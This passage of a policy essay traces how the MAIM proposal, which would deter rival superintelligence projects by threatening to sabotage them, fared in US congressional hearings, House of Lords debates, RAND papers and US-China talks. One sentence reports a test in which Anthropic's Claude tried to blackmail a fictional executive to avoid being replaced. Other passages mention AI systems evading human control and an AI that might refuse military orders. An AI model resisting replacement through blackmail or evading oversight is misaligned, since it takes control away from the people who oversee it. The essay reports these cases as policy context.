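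Local officials have encountered the same worry about attacks. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report posted on the website of Prince William County in Virginia, says Chinese espionage has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab and that the labs are open to sabotage. It considers the stakes too high to let this continue, whereas MAIM depends on the labs remaining partly exposed. The report also mentions the Commission's Manhattan Project recommendation. Local planning authorities would be responsible for carrying out much of the MAIM paper's advice about where to build datacenters, but they have no role in nuclear strategy and every reason to think about jobs, noise and tax revenue.

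### Schmidt and Wang before Congress

On 9 April 2025 Schmidt and Wang appeared before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which was considering how to supply AI companies with enough electricity. According to the transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the hearing grew out of a talk Schmidt gave at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, a book he had written with Henry Kissinger. Guthrie said the book had given him "a sense of mission", which he summed up as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI".

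This is the clearest evidence that any of the three authors influenced an American legislator. But the influence came from a different book, and Guthrie concluded from it that America had to win.

Schmidt's opening statement contained the first half of the argument for MAIM. He said that the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and that if China got there first, it would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict or deal with. This worried him much more than Taiwan did. He told the committee, "It is crucial that America get there first," but he did not say that rivals would sabotage whoever was ahead.

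If Schmidt's description of the danger is right, Beijing has the same reason to fear an American superintelligence, as he and his co-authors had argued in TIME a month earlier. His statement could be reconciled with that argument if America reached superintelligence first by a small margin, after a slow and supervised advance, and the paper does recommend that the United States stay competitive. But Schmidt mentioned none of this in his five minutes, and a legislator who heard only the statement would reasonably have concluded that he wanted to race.

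In his longer submission, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) again wrote that America was in a race it had to win. He also wanted channels between the United States and China for shared dangers such as bioterrorism and accidental escalation. The risks he listed include China reaching a "monopoly leadership position" or beginning "preparatory attacks", which is the closest the document comes to the paper's subject. It proposes a White House council on technology competition, ideally led by the vice president, but does not propose threatening anyone's AI project.

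Schmidt's requests to Congress would have mixed effects on MAIM. He said companies were planning datacenters of 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten nuclear power plants, and expected datacenters to need another 29 gigawatts by 2027. Three sites of 10 gigawatts could use all of that, as could 29 sites of 1 gigawatt, but a saboteur would much prefer the three larger sites. He also asked for far more spending on cybersecurity in the energy sector, with high mandatory standards. This is consistent with the paper's call for protection against terrorists and criminals, but good defences for the grid would also make it harder for a rival government to stop a training run by cutting off the power.

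He also remarked that many datacenters were being built in "the heartland", where they brought growth to places that rarely had much. His own paper recommends building them far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people, but here he gave only the economic reason. A policy that fits MAIM may therefore have been proposed for another reason, even by someone who supports MAIM.

Wang's testimony was further from the paper. The first of his four themes was "dominate", by which he meant that the government should gather its data into a national reserve and make it usable for AI. He also wanted federal agencies to use AI agents, a single national standard to replace differing state laws, and American technology to spread abroad. MAIM allows this kind of commercial and administrative leadership, but the paper describes sabotage as the response to a bid for AI dominance. A Chinese analyst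 who read both documents might therefore be unsure which kind of dominance Wang meant.

One of Wang's smaller requests was for NIST, the US standards agency, to develop ways of measuring AI systems and spread them through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would help with verification, because inspectors from rival countries would need some agreed measurements, but Wang presented it as a way to persuade undecided countries to choose Western technology over Chinese.

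Their silence about MAIM is fairly weak evidence of what they thought, because the hearing was about energy and witnesses tend to speak to what a committee can do. Schmidt also discussed the idea openly that spring, when he described the bombing of datacenters to a TED audience. Still, the authors used their opening statements to a large group of legislators to ask for other things.

### A witness who wanted to survive the race

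Mark Beall came closer to the concerns behind the paper in June 2025, when he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Beall, a former official who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was by then in charge of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the familiar competition for economic and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". In his written statement (Beall, 2025), he said this race "cannot be won – only survived", and compared it with the superpowers stepping back from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. He thought any country developing superintelligence under present conditions could cause an existential crisis,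 and that the two governments might need a treaty.

MAIM's supporters would agree with much of this, including the separation of ordinary competition from the dangerous kind. They differ from Beall on how the two governments get to a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage to bring a reluctant rival into negotiations. Beall relied on both sides recognising the danger of the technology, and on verification good enough to make a deal possible. As a first step at home, he asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk that people would lose control of them or turn them into weapons.

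In the spoken version, recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he would consider a narrow dialogue with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. The timing is a weakness in his plan, because governments that began talking only then would have little time to agree on inspections, which took the United States and the Soviet Union decades. The written statement leaves out that condition and says America should be open to such a dialogue.

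The other two witnesses were less interested in talks. Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, warned that America could lose if it "slow[ed] our momentum" out of fear and let China overtake it. He thought early restrictions on nuclear technology worked well because the technology was well defined and few people had the knowledge, but he expected export controls on AI to be insufficient by themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which the company's Claude model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He said Americans could manage such risks at home, "but we can't manage this in China."

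A government that believed Clark's last remark would have one of the motives for sabotage under MAIM, since an accident in a Chinese lab could harm Americans. Clark's remedy was stricter export controls on chips. These already let Washington slow a rival's AI with much less risk of war than a cyberattack, and Congress was used to debating them. That may be one reason lawmakers felt no need for a new doctrine. Export controls work slowly, though, and wouldn't stop a project that already had its chips.

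The chairman, John Moolenaar, was also promoting the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location. Hendrycks and Khoja later listed chip location checks among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. Moolenaar wanted to stop smuggling, after his committee had investigated how the Chinese company DeepSeek got its chips. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in a single year. The bill would help Washington find American chips in China but would not help Beijing monitor chips in American datacenters, whereas a deterrence regime needs each side to be able to monitor the other.

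The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, shared the fear of losing control and illustrated it with a clip from *The Matrix*. He was preparing a bill to require AGI to follow human values and obey the law. He also said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Kyle Chan questioned this sort of claim before another House committee ten months later. A bill like Krishnamoorthi's would restrain American companies whatever China did, without needing a threat from a rival.

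Anxiety about AI had spread in Congress by the following spring. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office, a House subcommittee roundtable that April turned to existential concerns. Members' worries included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, and an AI system that might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. A deterrence policy would need legislators and officials to agree that a rival's superintelligence was the urgent problem, but these members were still weighing many dangers.

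### Restraint without deterrence in the House of Lords

British politicians debated stopping superintelligence altogether. In early January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he was responding to a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. The warning concerned AI itself, not a foreign government's lead in it.

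Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked for an international moratorium. Hansard records that he thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support. He argued that no country, including Trump's America and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or critical infrastructure. He also argued that the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention showed that rivals could reach agreements.

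Several peers saw the same difficulties with a moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues had raised. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, agreed that it would be hard to enforce but saw no other hope.

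Hendrycks and colleagues had used these problems to argue for a threat of sabotage, but the peers drew quite different conclusions. Neville-Jones wanted British institutions to take the lead and companies to report what they were doing, subject to audit. Tarassenko backed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and suggested giving the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, legal powers to examine companies' models. These preferences may reflect Britain's position as a middle power. Rules and inspections would give it more influence than threats, since it would struggle to deter the United States or China by sabotage and many of the projects it might worry about belong to its closest ally.

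The phrase "red line" can mislead, because in the same debate it had a different meaning than it has under MAIM. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, says he joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent people launched at the UN General Assembly. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A red line in this sense is something countries promise each other not to do, whereas under MAIM it is the point at which a rival may attack, whether or not the racing country ever agreed to it. Clement-Jones's historical example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which countries joined to protect the ozone layer because they faced a common danger.

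The government accepted neither approach. The Church Times reported that Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, said AI had to remain "secure and controllable". She added that Britain's ambition to be a global leader in developing and using AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, described this as the government's way of dismissing the moratorium. The following week another government spokesman, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, then about four years away, and, according to Hansard, pointed to the AI Security Institute's work assessing the risks.

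Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, that the world had so far "been fortunate" not to destroy itself with nuclear weapons and could not expect the same luck with AI beyond human control (Browne, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, took the nuclear standoff as a source of stability. If Browne is right and avoiding nuclear war was partly luck, copying the standoff's structure would also copy its risk. He was, however, more worried about uncontrolled AI than about war between states.

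### Did it reach officials through think tanks?

Mazarr, who disagrees with MAIM, makes the strongest claim about its reach. In his essay, he calls it probably the most widely discussed diagnosis of, and prescription for, instability on the path to superintelligence. He is well placed to judge, but the people discussing it were mostly researchers like him. At think tanks, policy analysts examined the proposal and more often than not recommended something else.

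RAND is the most important of these channels because it does much of its work for the US government and published commentary on MAIM within about a week of the paper. But RAND says its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors, so its researchers' interest in MAIM is not a sign that the Pentagon is interested.

Its later papers mostly treat deterrence as one part of a larger problem. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) thought the AI Action Plan listed useful short- and medium-term steps but that Washington was paying little attention to a comprehensive strategy. They set out six archetypal strategies and looked for "no-regret steps", which are worth taking whichever strategy a government eventually prefers. Much of MAIM would pass that test, including better intelligence about rival projects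 and research on verification. A declared threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would not, because it is hard to withdraw and could do a lot of harm if the reasoning behind it turned out to be wrong.

Another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), tries to turn polarised arguments about AGI into work on concrete strategies. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements that let people live alongside it while keeping real control over their lives, and a global security architecture stable enough to give countries the chance to build those arrangements. In these terms, MAIM is a proposal for the security architecture, and its supporters hope the time it buys will help countries build the arrangements. Its critics doubt that a regime of threatened sabotage would be stable enough to do either.

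Two other RAND publications explain why officials might hesitate to commit themselves. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, Chorev and Predd (2025) advised policymakers to weigh competing AI strategies with humility because nobody can know how the technology will develop. They wanted Washington to plan now for a crisis, as it had failed to do before the September 11 attacks. A RAND model of the AI race, written for policymakers and general readers, suggests that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. MAIM also depends on common knowledge, but mainly of how a rival will respond.

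MAIM could probably enter government most easily through crisis planning, which Chorev and Predd advised. An official can ask what the United States would do if China seemed close to superintelligence, and list sabotage as an option, without endorsing a doctrine. Stokes's report for CNAS also recommended such planning. These plans are normally secret, so the public record would show very little even if the Pentagon had adopted every rung of the escalation ladder. But secret planning would not be MAIM, which requires rivals to know about the threat.

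### The talks of September 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, and Washington also announced a channel for handling AI incidents. This is the closest the two governments have come to the kind of contact MAIM's supporters want. Hendrycks and Khoja had hoped that rivals would clarify their red lines by talking. If a training run failed, an incident channel could also help the government behind it find out whether the cause was sabotage or a bug.

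But Beall, Qi Haotian and Mazarr had all recommended some form of contact between the two governments without a threat of sabotage behind it. Evidence that the paper had influenced the talks would have to be more specific, such as an official saying that Washington should hold back because Beijing might otherwise attack its datacenters.

The month's other initiatives dealt mainly with companies. The White House signed a voluntary accord with leading American AI firms, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to police themselves. The accord put no obligation on China and would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about an American breakthrough. Amodei's call to slow development also came from a company, and fear of foreign sabotage was not one of his two main reasons.
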